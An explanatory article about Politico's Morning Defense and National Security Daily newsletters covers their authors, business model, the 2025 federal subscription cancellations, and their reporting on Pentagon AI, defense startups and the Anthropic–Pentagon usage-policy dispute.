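# Politico's Morning Defense and National Security Daily on military AI

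## What the two newsletters are and who writes them

Politico is an American news company that covers politics and public policy, mostly online. The banker and media executive Robert Allbritton founded it in 2007 and backed two Washington Post journalists, John Harris and Jim VandeHei, to run its newsroom. The German publisher Axel Springer has owned it since 2021. As of January 2024 the company employed about 1,100 people, roughly a third of them at Politico Europe, which is based in Brussels.

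Two of Politico's email newsletters cover the US military and national security. Morning Defense goes out at the start of the working day and covers the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration prefers to call the Department of War), Congress and the defense industry. It is part of Politico Pro, a paid policy-news service that companies, lobbyists, associations and government offices buy by subject area. Prices start in the high four figures. National Security Daily, or NatSec Daily, is free, comes out in the afternoon and covers foreign policy, defense and intelligence.

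The two newsletters overlap in subject. A committee vote on money for attack drones better suits Morning Defense, and a dispute with an ally over where those drones may fly better suits NatSec Daily, but either could carry both stories. Each newsletter has a lead author, whom Politico calls the anchor.

This account draws on what others have reported about the newsletters, not on the newsletter issues themselves. Most of the history comes from trade-press notices of hires and departures, staff memos that other outlets printed, and writers' biographies from later employers or conference hosts. These sources cover changes of author well but give little detail about layout and length.

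### Morning Defense

Morning Defense copied the format of Playbook, an early-morning email about Washington politics that the Politico reporter Mike Allen began in June 2007. Within a few years Playbook had a large following in the capital. Politico then started Pulse, a health care newsletter. In an April memo to the staff, VandeHei (2010) announced a big expansion of policy coverage and said Politico would apply "the formula of smart morning products, newsy blogs and analysis" to several more beats.

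Morning Defense was among Politico's first morning newsletters. Gordon Lubold, who had written about Iraq and Afghanistan for Army Times and The Christian Science Monitor, launched it in May 2010. According to Adweek's *Why Can't Politico Find its Nat. Security Groove?*, the idea was a "Playbook" for defense types. Lubold left after eight months for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a congressionally funded organization that works to prevent and end wars. USIP's *Journalist Gordon Lubold Joins U.S. Institute of Peace* (2011) described Morning Defense as a "blog and tip sheet" with a wide readership among national security professionals. Newsrooms use "tip sheet" to mean a run of short items on what is about to happen and who is behind it. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, has since called Morning Defense an "email column." These labels all describe a daily roundup written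 under one reporter's name and in that reporter's voice.

Three writers left Morning Defense in under two years, by the count in Adweek's *Politico Puts Perky Spin on Morning Defense Transition*. Philip Ewing followed Lubold and stayed less than six months. Ewing had covered the Navy for the Military Times newspapers and went on to run a blog about weapons buying, according to *Phil Ewing Joins Military.com as Editor of DoD Buzz*, Military.com's 2011 announcement. Chuck Hoskinson had the job next and left for Navy Times. Tim Grieve, then the editor of Politico Pro, called Hoskinson's replacement, Austin Wright, a "natural" for Morning Defense. Adweek wondered how long Wright would stay. The exchange is gossip, but Grieve's praise shows that the newsletter had by then come under Politico Pro.

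The tenures of later anchors are harder to date. Brookings' *Greg Hellman*, an undated biography on the think tank's website, describes Hellman as a Politico Pro defense reporter who wrote Morning Defense and covered Congress. Hellman had earlier worked on policy against the Islamic State at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, and so probably began writing the newsletter no earlier than the mid-2010s. Other reporters may well have written it between Wright and Joe Gould, whom Politico hired as anchor in April 2023.

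Chris Roush of the trade site Talking Biz News reported in *Politico hires Gould to cover defense industry* (2023) that, alongside the newsletter, Gould would cover the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees, which oversee weapons exports. Hellman had also written the newsletter while covering Congress, and Ewing had been Politico's Pentagon correspondent. So the anchor of Morning Defense has usually been a working reporter who covers some of the same people the newsletter is about, rather than an editor who compiles other people's stories.

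The anchors' careers are also a clue to the newsletter's outlook. Gould came from Defense News, after five years at Army Times and a stint at Inside the Army. Lubold had also worked at Army Times, Ewing came from its sister papers, and Hoskinson left for one of them. Morning Defense has hired people from, and lost people to, the specialist press that covers the armed services for their members and suppliers.

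### National Security Daily

Politico started NatSec Daily in 2021 and mostly looked elsewhere for its writers. Alexander Ward, the first anchor, had been White House and national security reporter at Vox, a general-interest news site. *Alexander Ward*, a speaker biography from the Aspen Security Forum, gives his beat as the White House's role in making foreign policy and "the power players shaping national security policy in Washington." Morning Defense focuses more on committees and contracts. Ward also helped report Politico's 2022 scoop on the Supreme Court's draft opinion overturning Roe v. Wade. Matt Berg, another Politico reporter, also wrote NatSec Daily before its next change of anchor.

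Ward and Lara Seligman, who covered the Pentagon for Politico, left for The Wall Street Journal in June 2024, according to Roush (2024) in *WSJ hires Politico reporters Ward, Seligman*. Politico relaunched the newsletter that September under Robbie Gramer, who had spent eight years at Foreign Policy magazine reporting on the State Department and Congress. Harris, Anderlini and other top editors mentioned the relaunch in a staff memo, *POLITICO announces Transatlantic Security Team*. They called NatSec Daily a "flagship" and praised its new anchor but did not describe its format.

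Gramer stayed less than a year before following Ward to The Wall Street Journal, as Roush (2025) reported in July 2025 in *WSJ hires Gramer to cover national security*. Six weeks later Politico gave its national security newsletter to Daniella Cheslow, until then its deputy technology editor. *Politico deputy tech editor switches to nat security newsletter* (Roush, 2025) lists her earlier jobs, mostly in general news: AFP in Jerusalem, the business desk at NPR, local radio in Washington, and audio reporting for the Journal. Ward and Gramer had both covered foreign policy and national security before taking the job, while Cheslow had edited stories about technology companies and their regulation, which is at least a useful background for a newsletter that now has to cover AI.

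### The Global Security reorganization

Harris and the other editors used the memo that mentioned Gramer's arrival mainly to put Politico's defense, foreign affairs and cybersecurity coverage under one person. Dave Brown, until then the defense editor, became deputy managing editor for global security, with authority over every reporter and editor in North America who covered those subjects. Brown was responsible for stories for both paying subscribers and the public homepage.

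Three desks reported to Brown. Heidi Vogt, previously the national security editor, took over foreign affairs, with instructions to focus on diplomacy and intelligence. Rosie Perper took cybersecurity. Brown's old post as defense editor was vacant until December, when Politico gave it to Jessica Meyers, its deputy standards and ethics editor (Roush, 2024, *Politico taps Meyers as defense editor*). In their memo, the editors kept Vogt in charge of NatSec Daily but did not mention Morning Defense, which would fall to the defense desk by subject.

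About two years before the 2024 plan, Zapler and Linzer, then Politico's managing editor and executive editor, announced that Vogt would bring three cybersecurity reporters into the national security team. They wrote that formally merging the two groups made sense for the coverage. The 2024 plan made cybersecurity a separate unit again, though still under Brown. In that respect, the reorganization separated the subjects more than it blended them, but it did unify the chain of command.

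The other half of the plan was to fully integrate the American teams with their counterparts at Politico Europe. Brown was to design and carry out the integration, and all the desks were to work closely with Jan Cienski, Politico Europe's defense editor. The editors cited the wars in Ukraine and Israel as stories the two newsrooms had already covered together. They conceded that the change would bring "growing pains," probably because Politico wanted its reporters both to lead coverage of their region for readers there, "subscribers above all," and to connect one region with another. A lobbyist who pays for news of a House subcommittee may not want a story from Brussels instead.

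The memo also hints at the house voice. It praises Brown as an editor who could supply ship classes, policy criticism and tabloid puns, and credits Brown with the headline "Mar-a-NATO," about foreign leaders' courtship of Trump's circle in the summer of 2024.

### How things stand in late 2026

By early 2026, Global Security was the name of a newsletter as well as a team. Govini, a defense software company, listed Gould as a speaker at a conference that year, and Govini's *Joe Gould* describes him as anchor of the Global Security newsletter and "former anchor" of Morning Defense. When Gould left Politico in March, Roush (2026), in *Reporter Gould departing Politico*, described the two roles the same way and named no successor. Gould went to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, whose staff biography of him, *Joe Gould*, lists both newsletters as past work.

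It is unclear whether Global Security replaced Morning Defense or runs alongside it. The wording could mean that the newsletter was renamed to match the new team and Gould stayed on as anchor, or equally that Gould moved to a different newsletter and someone else took over Morning Defense. A renaming is perhaps the simpler reading, since no successor to Gould at Morning Defense has been found, but it is not unusual for a newsroom to leave a successor unannounced. It is also unclear who writes either newsletter now.

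Nothing ties Global Security to NatSec Daily in the same way. NatSec Daily had its own anchor, a different desk and a different readership, and Cheslow is its most recent publicly named author. It is also unclear whether Cheslow still writes it at the end of 2026, and whether it still has the old title. Because of this uncertainty, a 2026 story that another outlet credits only to "Politico" can't safely be assigned to either newsletter.

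The team behind the newsletters was still hiring in June 2026, when Meyers and two fellow editors announced that Mark Satter, who had covered defense for six years at CQ Roll Call, would join what they called a "growing Global Security team." He would cover defense policy from Capitol Hill to the Pentagon, according to the announcement, which Roush (2026) reproduced in *Politico hires Satter to cover defense*. The editors did not mention a newsletter.

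In March 2026 Politico picked Jonathan Greenberger, an executive vice president, to succeed Harris as editor-in-chief. According to Semafor's *Politico taps a new top editor* (2026), Greenberger had persuaded Axel Springer that Politico must make more of its global position or lose out to Washington rivals and to AI. That argument is close to the one behind the 2024 reorganization, so the transatlantic structure Harris helped create will probably continue under Greenberger.

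### Terms from the Pentagon beat

Coverage of military AI uses terms that people in the field rarely explain. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that soldiers launch into an area to find and strike enemy radars on its own is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that a pilot steers by video link is not.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often think it does.

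Congress shapes military AI policy mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The bill sets policy for the Pentagon and authorizes programs and spending levels, while separate appropriations bills supply the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members who want a new rule on military AI usually try to add it to that bill.

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of that supplier's products in military work. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced one against Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, in a dispute over AI safety that also led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump orders federal agencies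 to stop using Anthropic technology* that the designation could prevent US military vendors from working with Anthropic. A contractor that builds software for the Pentagon may therefore have to drop Anthropic as a supplier too.

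## Who pays for the newsletters and who reads them

The free and paid sides of Politico's business help each other. Free newsletters such as NatSec Daily draw a wide audience that advertisers will pay to reach. Some of those readers work for organizations that need more detail on one subject, such as defense or health care, and can afford to buy their staff Pro, which includes Morning Defense.

### How Politico Pro makes money

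Politico launched Pro in 2011 because it didn't want to depend on advertising alone. Cally Baute, a Politico executive, told WARC, an advertising research company, that having one source of revenue had left the business "really vulnerable." Politico considered a cheap consumer subscription, such as $8.99 a month, but decided against it, and Pro costs thousands of dollars a seat. Politico also uses what it learns about subscribers to help advertisers reach them, according to Baute. Most of those advertisers want to argue for a policy or improve a company's reputation.

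Kate Day, Politico's senior executive editor in Europe, compared Pro to a Playbook for people interested in a single area, according to the trade site Press Gazette (Maher, 2025, *Politico Europe reports ‘significant growth’ as its team reaches 350 people*). Subscribers get software as well as newsletters, including an AI system that writes custom policy reports from Politico's data and journalism.

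Politico Pro covered three policy areas when it began and 16 by the time Digiday published *Politico now has 20,000 paid subscribers*, probably in 2017 or 2018. Over the same period, the price of a five-person subscription rose from $2,495 to $8,000. Before adding a feature, Politico estimated how many subscribers would find it useful. If more than half would, Politico added the feature to Pro and raised the price. Otherwise, it sold the feature separately. The sales and editorial teams met every week, but Bobby Moran, then Politico's general manager, said a "firewall" stopped the business side from telling editors what to cover.

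Pro now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. It made over $100 million in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *How conspiracy theories about Politico led Trump to cancel subscriptions*, an NPR story that took the figure from Vanity Fair. Maher cites the same magazine for total company revenue of $250 million that year. If that total is right, Day's estimate that Pro generates 50% to 60% of revenue would put Pro between $125 million and $150 million. In 2018, the whole company took in $113 million and made a profit of $2 million, according to Digiday's *Politico plots sales team growth to reach $135 million in revenue*.

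Politico also says that nearly all its clients renew. Fortune (2015) gave a renewal rate of about 93%, and Moran put it above 90% at the end of 2018. Both numbers come from the company and predate the loss of most of Pro's federal customers.

### What a seat costs

Federal agencies have to disclose what they buy, so their orders offer a rare look at Pro's prices. In December 2024 the Department of Energy renewed Pro for 172 subscribers, according to HigherGov's *89303025PMA000335*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts. The department sought no competing bids because it believed that only Politico could supply the service. It first valued the order at $388,720, for a term of about a year:

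$388,720 ÷ 172 = $2,260 per seat

The department later raised the value to $399,091, or about $2,320 a seat if the number of subscribers stayed the same.

Other agencies paid broadly similar prices. The Energy Department had bought 25 seats the year before, according to HigherGov's *89303023PFE000093*. OpenTheBooks, which campaigns against government waste, lists a payment by the Department of Health and Human Services in *TOO MANY SUBSCRIPTIONS?*. The Washington Examiner's *Politico Pro and the swamp economy* reports an order from the White House budget office in Trump's first term, and HigherGov's *N6426724P5048* lists one from the Navy, apparently for eight users.

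| Buyer | Year | Seats | Price | Price per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House budget office | 2019 | 45 | $67,195 | $1,493 |
| Energy Department | 2023 | 25 | $56,000 | $2,240 |
| Energy Department | 2024 | 172 | $388,720 | $2,260 |
| Health and Human Services | 2024 | 49 | $140,203 | $2,861 |
| Naval Sea Systems Command | 2024 | 8 | $27,820 | $3,478 |

Press reports usually quote a much higher price. The New York Sun's *White House Pulls the Plug on Agencies Subscribing to Politico’s ‘Pro’ Service* puts a single subscription at about $10,000 a year, and The Washington Times (2025) gives $12,000 to $15,000 for a base subscription. These prices are most likely for an account that several people may share. The five-person subscription at $8,000 cost $1,600 per person. The State Department's one-year order for $13,000, listed in HigherGov's *19AQMM24P0625*, falls within The Washington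 Times's range, but the number of users is unknown.

Still, $10,000 for one reader could be right. A small trade association that wants Morning Defense for its only lobbyist may have to buy the smallest account on offer and pay the full price for one reader, while a department with 172 readers spreads the cost. Prices also depend on the policy areas and the version of the product, since some agencies bought "Pro" and others "Pro Plus."

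### The 2025 cancellations

On February 4, 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a technical fault delayed Politico's payroll. Trump supporters on X searched USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending, and found that the government had paid Politico $8.2 million in the past year. They concluded that USAID had been funding Politico and that the money had run out. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting team DOGE, reposted the claim, according to Axios' *DOGE targets government media subscriptions after MAGA attacks*.

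All federal agencies together spent $8.2 million on Politico's products. USAID's share in 2024 was $24,000, for E&E News, Politico's energy and environment service. Some reports give $44,000, which covers two fiscal years.

On Wednesday Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, repeated the USAID claim and said the payments would stop. On Thursday President Trump alleged that billions of stolen dollars had gone to news organizations as a payoff for flattering stories about Democrats. Axios reported the same day that the White House had emailed the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The White House told GSA to pull all contracts for Politico, E&E News, the BBC and Bloomberg, and to cancel all of its own media contracts.

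Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and John Harris, then its editor-in-chief, responded in a note to readers that the company had never received a government subsidy or grant and that agencies bought Pro through ordinary procurement. "This is not funding. It is a transaction," they wrote, as quoted in Naughtie's *White House cancels millions in Politico subscriptions amid Musk-led budget cuts*. The spending records support this point. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, also found no evidence of payment for favorable coverage and noted that Trump's first administration had spent $1 million to $1.5 million a year on the same subscriptions.

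The cancellations came quickly. The Agriculture Department ended its subscriptions on February 5. Veterans Affairs dropped a $178,000 contract, as Hagstrom (2025) reported for Fox News. On February 11 the State Department told embassies and consulates to cancel news subscriptions that weren't critical to their mission, and a later memo made Politico one of the priorities for cancellation, according to Poynter's *News Suppression*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended a $458,919 subscription to Politico and E&E News. The Energy Department moved the end date of its 172-seat order up from November 30 to February 5, but HigherGov still lists the full $399,091 as obligated, so the department may have saved little by ending the order early.

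The journalist Ken Klippenstein probably overstated slightly when he wrote that the government had canceled all federal contracts for Politico's premium services that week. Starbridge, which sells procurement data, lists a Pro renewal dated September 2025 through FEDLINK, a purchasing program for federal libraries, so at least one office seems to have kept its subscription or bought a new one. The White House order also didn't bind Congress, whose members and committees pay for Pro from their own budgets.

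#### The $16 million figure

*News outlet Politico got dragged into the USAID chaos* (Dyos, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that the government spends more than $16 million on Politico subscriptions, about twice the figure in the spending database. The higher figure came from an unnamed senior Politico executive, and the article doesn't say what period it covers.

Spending by Congress is too small to close the gap. House offices have paid Politico $11.9 million since 2017, or roughly $1.5 million a year, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025). Adding that to $8.2 million gives less than $10 million. A total for several years is more likely. Two years of agency spending at the 2024 rate would come to $16.4 million. OpenTheBooks also arrived at $16 million, for White House spending on Pro since 2017, but that can't be the White House alone because in the same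 analysis, Politico's best customer is Health and Human Services, at $6.9 million. The figure may instead cover the whole executive branch over eight years. The executive could have meant either total. For a single year, $8.2 million is the better figure because it has a date and comes from public records.

#### What it cost Politico

Maher estimated that the lost contracts were worth about 3% of Politico's revenue. Donnelly (2025), in *Government to Cancel Media Subscriptions*, expected the loss to hurt publishers without threatening the survival of any, and suggested that chaos in Washington might bring Politico new private customers.

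A year later the company was still trying to win the money back. *POLITICO's Baton Pass* (Korach, 2026) reports that Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, spoke to Politico's staff about the lost subscriptions in February 2026. In January, Politico had laid off 3% of its staff and announced a subscription service for hedge funds, banks and other investors. TheWrap's *Politico Lays Off 3% of Staff, Offers Buyouts to Several Newsroom Divisions* quotes Sheikholeslami as saying the service could matter as much as the launch of Pro.

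In June 2026 Semafor reported that Politico would close E&E News as a separate brand and start new energy newsletters. *‘Government shouldn’t subsidize poor journalism’* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze News, linked the closure to the cancellations. This is plausible because the EPA and other agencies had been E&E's customers, but Politico presented the change as an expansion of its energy coverage. Politico's owner, Axel Springer, may also have wider problems. *Axel Springer’s U.S. Crisis* (Cartwright, 2026) described financial documents that "paint a bleak picture" of the company's American operations, which also include Business Insider.

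### Who reads them

Nobody appears to have published a survey, with a sample size, of how many congressional staff, officials or lobbyists read Morning Defense or NatSec Daily. The best independent evidence is the purchase records, which show who bought Pro but not who opens a newsletter.

The Pentagon was one of those buyers, apparently on a small scale. Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, placed its eight-user order in July 2024, and the government terminated it in February 2025. Washington Headquarters Services, which runs offices and support services for the Pentagon, ordered from Politico in June 2024, according to Starbridge, but the price isn't public. The Army Corps of Engineers had a larger order, with $60,700 committed and a ceiling of $134,100, according to Federal Compass' *Army Award*. But that order was for E&E News, which suits the Corps' work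 on dams and waterways, so it isn't evidence of interest in Morning Defense. Other Pentagon offices may have bought Pro under contracts that are harder to find.

Officials elsewhere in the national security system also had access. Several White House offices shared a Politico agreement, and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, contributed $11,725, according to HigherGov's *11316023A0011EOP*. That agreement ended in February 2025 too. In Congress, 38 House Republicans spent over $300,000 on Politico subscriptions in the first nine months of 2024, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Dyos, and Republican-led committees spent about $500,000 more. None of these records breaks down the spending by policy area, so some of the buyers may not have received Morning Defense.

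Politico's own figures cover Pro as a whole. Moran told Digiday that Pro had over 3,500 clients and 20,000 readers, out of 30 million monthly visitors to Politico. In February 2025 Döpfner told CNN that Pro had about 5,000 subscribers, 6% of them in government. He was probably counting organizations, since 6% would be only 300 people and the Energy Department's order alone covered 172.

Sheikholeslami and Harris told staff that the "overwhelming majority" of subscriptions were in the private sector. The small share of revenue that came from federal agencies supports their claim. It suggests that the typical paying reader of Morning Defense works for a contractor, a lobbying firm or a trade association rather than at the Pentagon. The cancellations probably increased the private sector's share of readers. An official who lost a Pro account could still sign up for NatSec Daily but would have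 needed another way to get Morning Defense.

### Rivals for the same readers

Punchbowl News, a Washington outlet that mainly covers Congress, launched a paid defense service in December 2025. The service is the closest rival to Morning Defense. According to Adragna and Reilly's *Welcome to Punchbowl News Defense*, subscribers get regular coverage, a Sunday newsletter on the week ahead, a quarterly edition, text alerts and monthly briefings with the reporters. The first edition, which Boeing sponsored, covered the annual defense bill, changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons, and who might next lead the defense committees. Punchbowl offers a demonstration and a free trial but doesn't advertise a price, so it's hard to say whether the service costs less than Pro.

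Defense One, a trade publication, competes more with NatSec Daily on price because its D Brief newsletter is free. Former paratrooper Ben Watson writes the D Brief, a morning roundup of military news from around the world, with news editor Jennifer Hlad. Defense One also sends weekly newsletters on battlefield technology and defense markets. DefenseScoop, another free trade site, focuses on the Pentagon's technology, including AI and software, so it overlaps with Politico on a narrower range of stories.

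Free competitors make specialist policy news harder to sell. Axios, which VandeHei and Allen started after leaving Politico, has moved the work of reporters on its paid policy coverage into its free newsletters. The media newsletter Status called this a "quiet retreat."

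## What they have reported on Pentagon AI, autonomous weapons and defense startups

Other publications have credited Politico with only a handful of stories on military AI, and they rarely mention which newsletter, if any, carried them. They have named National Security Daily for one item on how the Pentagon buys new technology, but none appears to have named Morning Defense for a story on AI. The paywall may be part of the reason, since few outside journalists can link to a Politico Pro newsletter that their readers can't open.

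### Startups and procurement

In 2021, its first year, NatSec Daily ran an item headed "The Pentagon's problem with new tech" about a study by Melissa Flagg and Jack Corrigan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The newsletter wrote that the study "slams" the military's dealings with small technology companies. The three short paragraphs of the item that CSET reprinted on its website are mostly quotations from the study's summary, with no figures and no reply from the Pentagon.

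The Pentagon had spent much of the previous decade opening offices to bring commercial technology into the military. *Ending Innovation Tourism* (Flagg and Corrigan, 2021) cites a March 2021 count of 28 such offices by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The best known is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. DIU looks for promising startups, pays them to build and test a prototype, and makes the successful ones eligible for bigger contracts elsewhere in the military. The process takes one to two years.

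The Pentagon funds and manages the innovation offices as research, while other officials, with separate budgets and a separate chain of command, buy the ships, planes and tanks. An innovation office can therefore award small research contracts, but after the prototype stage it can't place the large orders that would keep a young company in business. The term "innovation tourism" comes from Flagg and Corrigan's comparison of the offices to tourists who visit a shop, spend some money and move on.

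In fiscal year 2021, the Pentagon had about $248 billion for developing and buying equipment, and the Defense Innovation Unit got $66.9 million of it, less than 0.03%. Most of the money for contractors goes to companies the Pentagon already knows. From 2016 to 2020 it paid contractors $1.86 trillion, and five firms (Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman) received about a third.

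Flagg and Corrigan also wanted startups to work with the main contractor while it was still designing a system. A startup is more likely to make one of the thousands of parts in a destroyer's radar, or the software that runs them, than the radar or the ship. If the Navy adds the startup's product after the ship is built, the result can be harder to maintain and easier to hack. But the innovation offices had little contact with the officials in charge of the programs that build these systems.

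Flagg and Corrigan's claim that few of the offices' products had been bought on a large scale is harder to check. They had to infer it from public information because DIU and its counterparts disclose little about what they develop or who buys it. DIU's director at the time, Michael Brown, conceded that the unit was "just scratching the surface." Flagg and Corrigan didn't think a bigger budget for DIU would solve the problem. They recommended clearer goals, shared market research and more collaboration between the innovation offices and the buyers. They called these short-term fixes because they didn't expect Congress to overhaul the purchasing system soon.

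NatSec Daily reported the study's main point correctly, including that the offices themselves weren't at fault. But the research was someone else's, and there is no sign that the item affected policy. Breaking Defense, a trade site, gave the same study a full article.

CSET's website has two more mentions of this kind. *Easy access to guns makes domestic terror attacks harder to stop* reprints NatSec Daily's summary of a study of the problems China's military faces in building a cyber force, including a shortage of talent. According to CSET's *China's AI warpath* (2025), a Politico newsletter quoted the researcher Emelia Probasco in December 2025 on China's use of commercial technology to speed up battlefield planning, cyber operations and intelligence analysis. CSET doesn't name the newsletter. It may well have been NatSec Daily, but Politico also has technology newsletters.

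Think tanks track their press mentions, but lobbyists and congressional aides mostly don't, so the surviving record probably overstates how much of the newsletters' technology coverage comes from think tanks.

No outside source credits either newsletter with a story about a particular defense-tech startup, whether on a funding round, a contract or a failed test. Trade outlets publish such stories regularly. Williams and Hlad (2026) wrote in November about a drone maker founded in Ukraine and now worth $6 billion, in *Defense Business Brief*, a Defense One newsletter. DefenseScoop covered the second round of a Pentagon drone competition in September, and Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. An order of that size is much closer to what Flagg and Corrigan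 said startups needed, though small drones aren't the major ships and aircraft they had in mind.

### The Defense Digital Service

Politico's best-documented scoop on Pentagon technology is about the mass resignation of staff at the Defense Digital Service, a small office that built its own software. The office, nicknamed the "SWAT team of nerds," was set up in 2015 to bring Silicon Valley's speed to urgent military problems. Its staff had helped build tools for the withdrawal from Afghanistan, military aid to Ukraine and drone detection, according to *Pentagon's Defense Digital Service team resigns en masse* (2025), a summary of the Politico report by the Chicago radio station WLS-AM.

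On April 15, 2025, Politico reported that nearly everyone in the office was resigning under pressure from Elon Musk's DOGE. The director, Jennifer Hay, said on the record, "Either we die quickly or we die slowly," as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*.

The Defense Digital Service's staff had expected DOGE to want their help, because Musk's team was trying to automate work at the Pentagon and bring in AI, and some of them could do that. "We thought we were going to be called in," Hay told Politico, according to *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*, Reader Supported News' repost of the Daily Beast article. Instead, Hay and 11 others on the 14-person team took the administration's offer of deferred resignation, and the last two were also leaving. Every employee Politico interviewed would have stayed if not for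 DOGE.

The departures effectively closed the office by the start of May. Fourteen people are a tiny part of the Pentagon's technology workforce, so their loss probably did little to slow its overall adoption of AI. But the story showed that an administration rushing to adopt AI had driven out some of the people who could have built it in-house. The outlets that followed up credited Politico without mentioning either newsletter.

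### Civilian guardrails in military AI

In October 2025, Politico interviewed Mieke Eoyang, who was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy under President Biden. Eoyang argued that public chatbots are a poor fit for an organization that has to plan for lethal force, because AI companies train them to discourage violence. Albergotti (2026) pointed readers to the interview three months later in the Semafor article *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*.

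Eoyang also worried that the military's own people might misuse a chatbot, for example by leaking secrets, and that "malicious actors" might get hold of the tools. Some people in an organization as large as the Pentagon will break the rules. Public debate about military AI is mostly about what the military might do to others with "swarms of AI killer robots."

In *'Swarms of killer robots'*, Blaze News presented the interview as a claim that the military is afraid of AI, and asked Tyler Saltsman to respond. Saltsman runs EdgeRunner AI, which had just tested an offline chatbot with troops in Colorado and Kansas. He said the department was "not afraid of it" and called it concerning that people who were "clueless on technology" had held such senior positions. He sells the kind of offline system that the article offers as the answer to Eoyang's concerns. An offline model keeps soldiers' questions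 away from an outside company, but it does much less to stop an authorized soldier who intends harm.

The charge of fearfulness doesn't fit what Eoyang had written a month before the interview. In *Military AI needs guardrails*, an opinion article for Defense One, Eoyang (2025) wanted the Pentagon and AI companies to build models that could spot signs of psychological manipulation or an insider threat. Some questions to the model might be blocked, some redirected, and some reported to a commander at once. Eoyang presented these protections as a way to keep AI adoption on track, and praised the Trump administration for moving responsibility for AI to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Defense One published the argument first, and Politico then brought it to a more general audience.

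Eoyang and the Trump administration agreed that civilian restrictions don't suit military work. Eoyang wanted restrictions designed for the military instead. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the administration called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

### The Anthropic dispute

A usage policy is a company's rules about what customers may do with its product. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and its Claude was the first AI model on the department's classified networks. Its policy ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic and three competitors to accept "all lawful purposes" instead. Several news organizations broke parts of the story in early 2026:

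- On January 16, Semafor reported that Hegseth had meant Anthropic when he complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars."
- In mid-February, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* credits the Journal.
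- On February 15, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might end the relationship.
- On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to give in. Axios had this first, according to Newser's *Sources*, and Politico confirmed it with an official and a person familiar with the talks.
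- That evening, Semafor reported on an earlier argument about missile defense, in Albergotti's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026).
- Within a couple of days, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that AI policy experts found the ultimatum contradictory.

The missile argument took place in December, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, would Anthropic refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei told Michael to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed allowed missile defense.

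The two sides also disagreed about the Maduro raid. The military used Claude through the software company Palantir, and a senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the raid, and that the way the executive asked implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. The same official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work.

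That admission helps explain why Bordelon's experts objected. Hegseth had threatened both to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can compel companies to supply the government. Dean Ball, who had helped write President Trump's AI plans, told Politico that the Pentagon was forbidding its suppliers to use Claude while insisting that the Pentagon itself had to use it. Ball called this "incoherent," according to The Daily Beast's *'Incoherent' Pentagon Pete's Ultimatum Deemed 'Insane'*. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department official, also saw a contradiction and warned that such aggressive bargaining could discourage other Silicon Valley companies from working with the Pentagon.

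The experts' objection depends on Hegseth having meant to carry out both threats, because there's nothing illogical about threatening someone with one punishment or the other. The Daily Beast described the threats as alternatives, but a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that Hegseth would invoke the law and that Anthropic would "also" get the label. If that official was right, Ball and Sweeten had a strong case. Amodei made the same objection that Thursday, calling the threats "inherently contradictory," as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic cannot in good conscience accede to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*.

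Other outlets mostly credited Axios and Semafor for finding out what the two sides had said in private, and Politico for asking people with government experience whether the policy made sense. Politico's kind of story is useful to a contractor who has to guess what the Pentagon will do next, but it wasn't unique to Politico. DefenseScoop's *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon's threat to blacklist Anthropic* was similar, and included a warning that the move could have a chilling effect on other AI companies. Politico also had two sources of its own for the ultimatum. Other outlets tend to credit whoever was first, so they may have overlooked reporting in which Politico was a close second. None of them mentions coverage of the dispute in NatSec Daily or Morning Defense.

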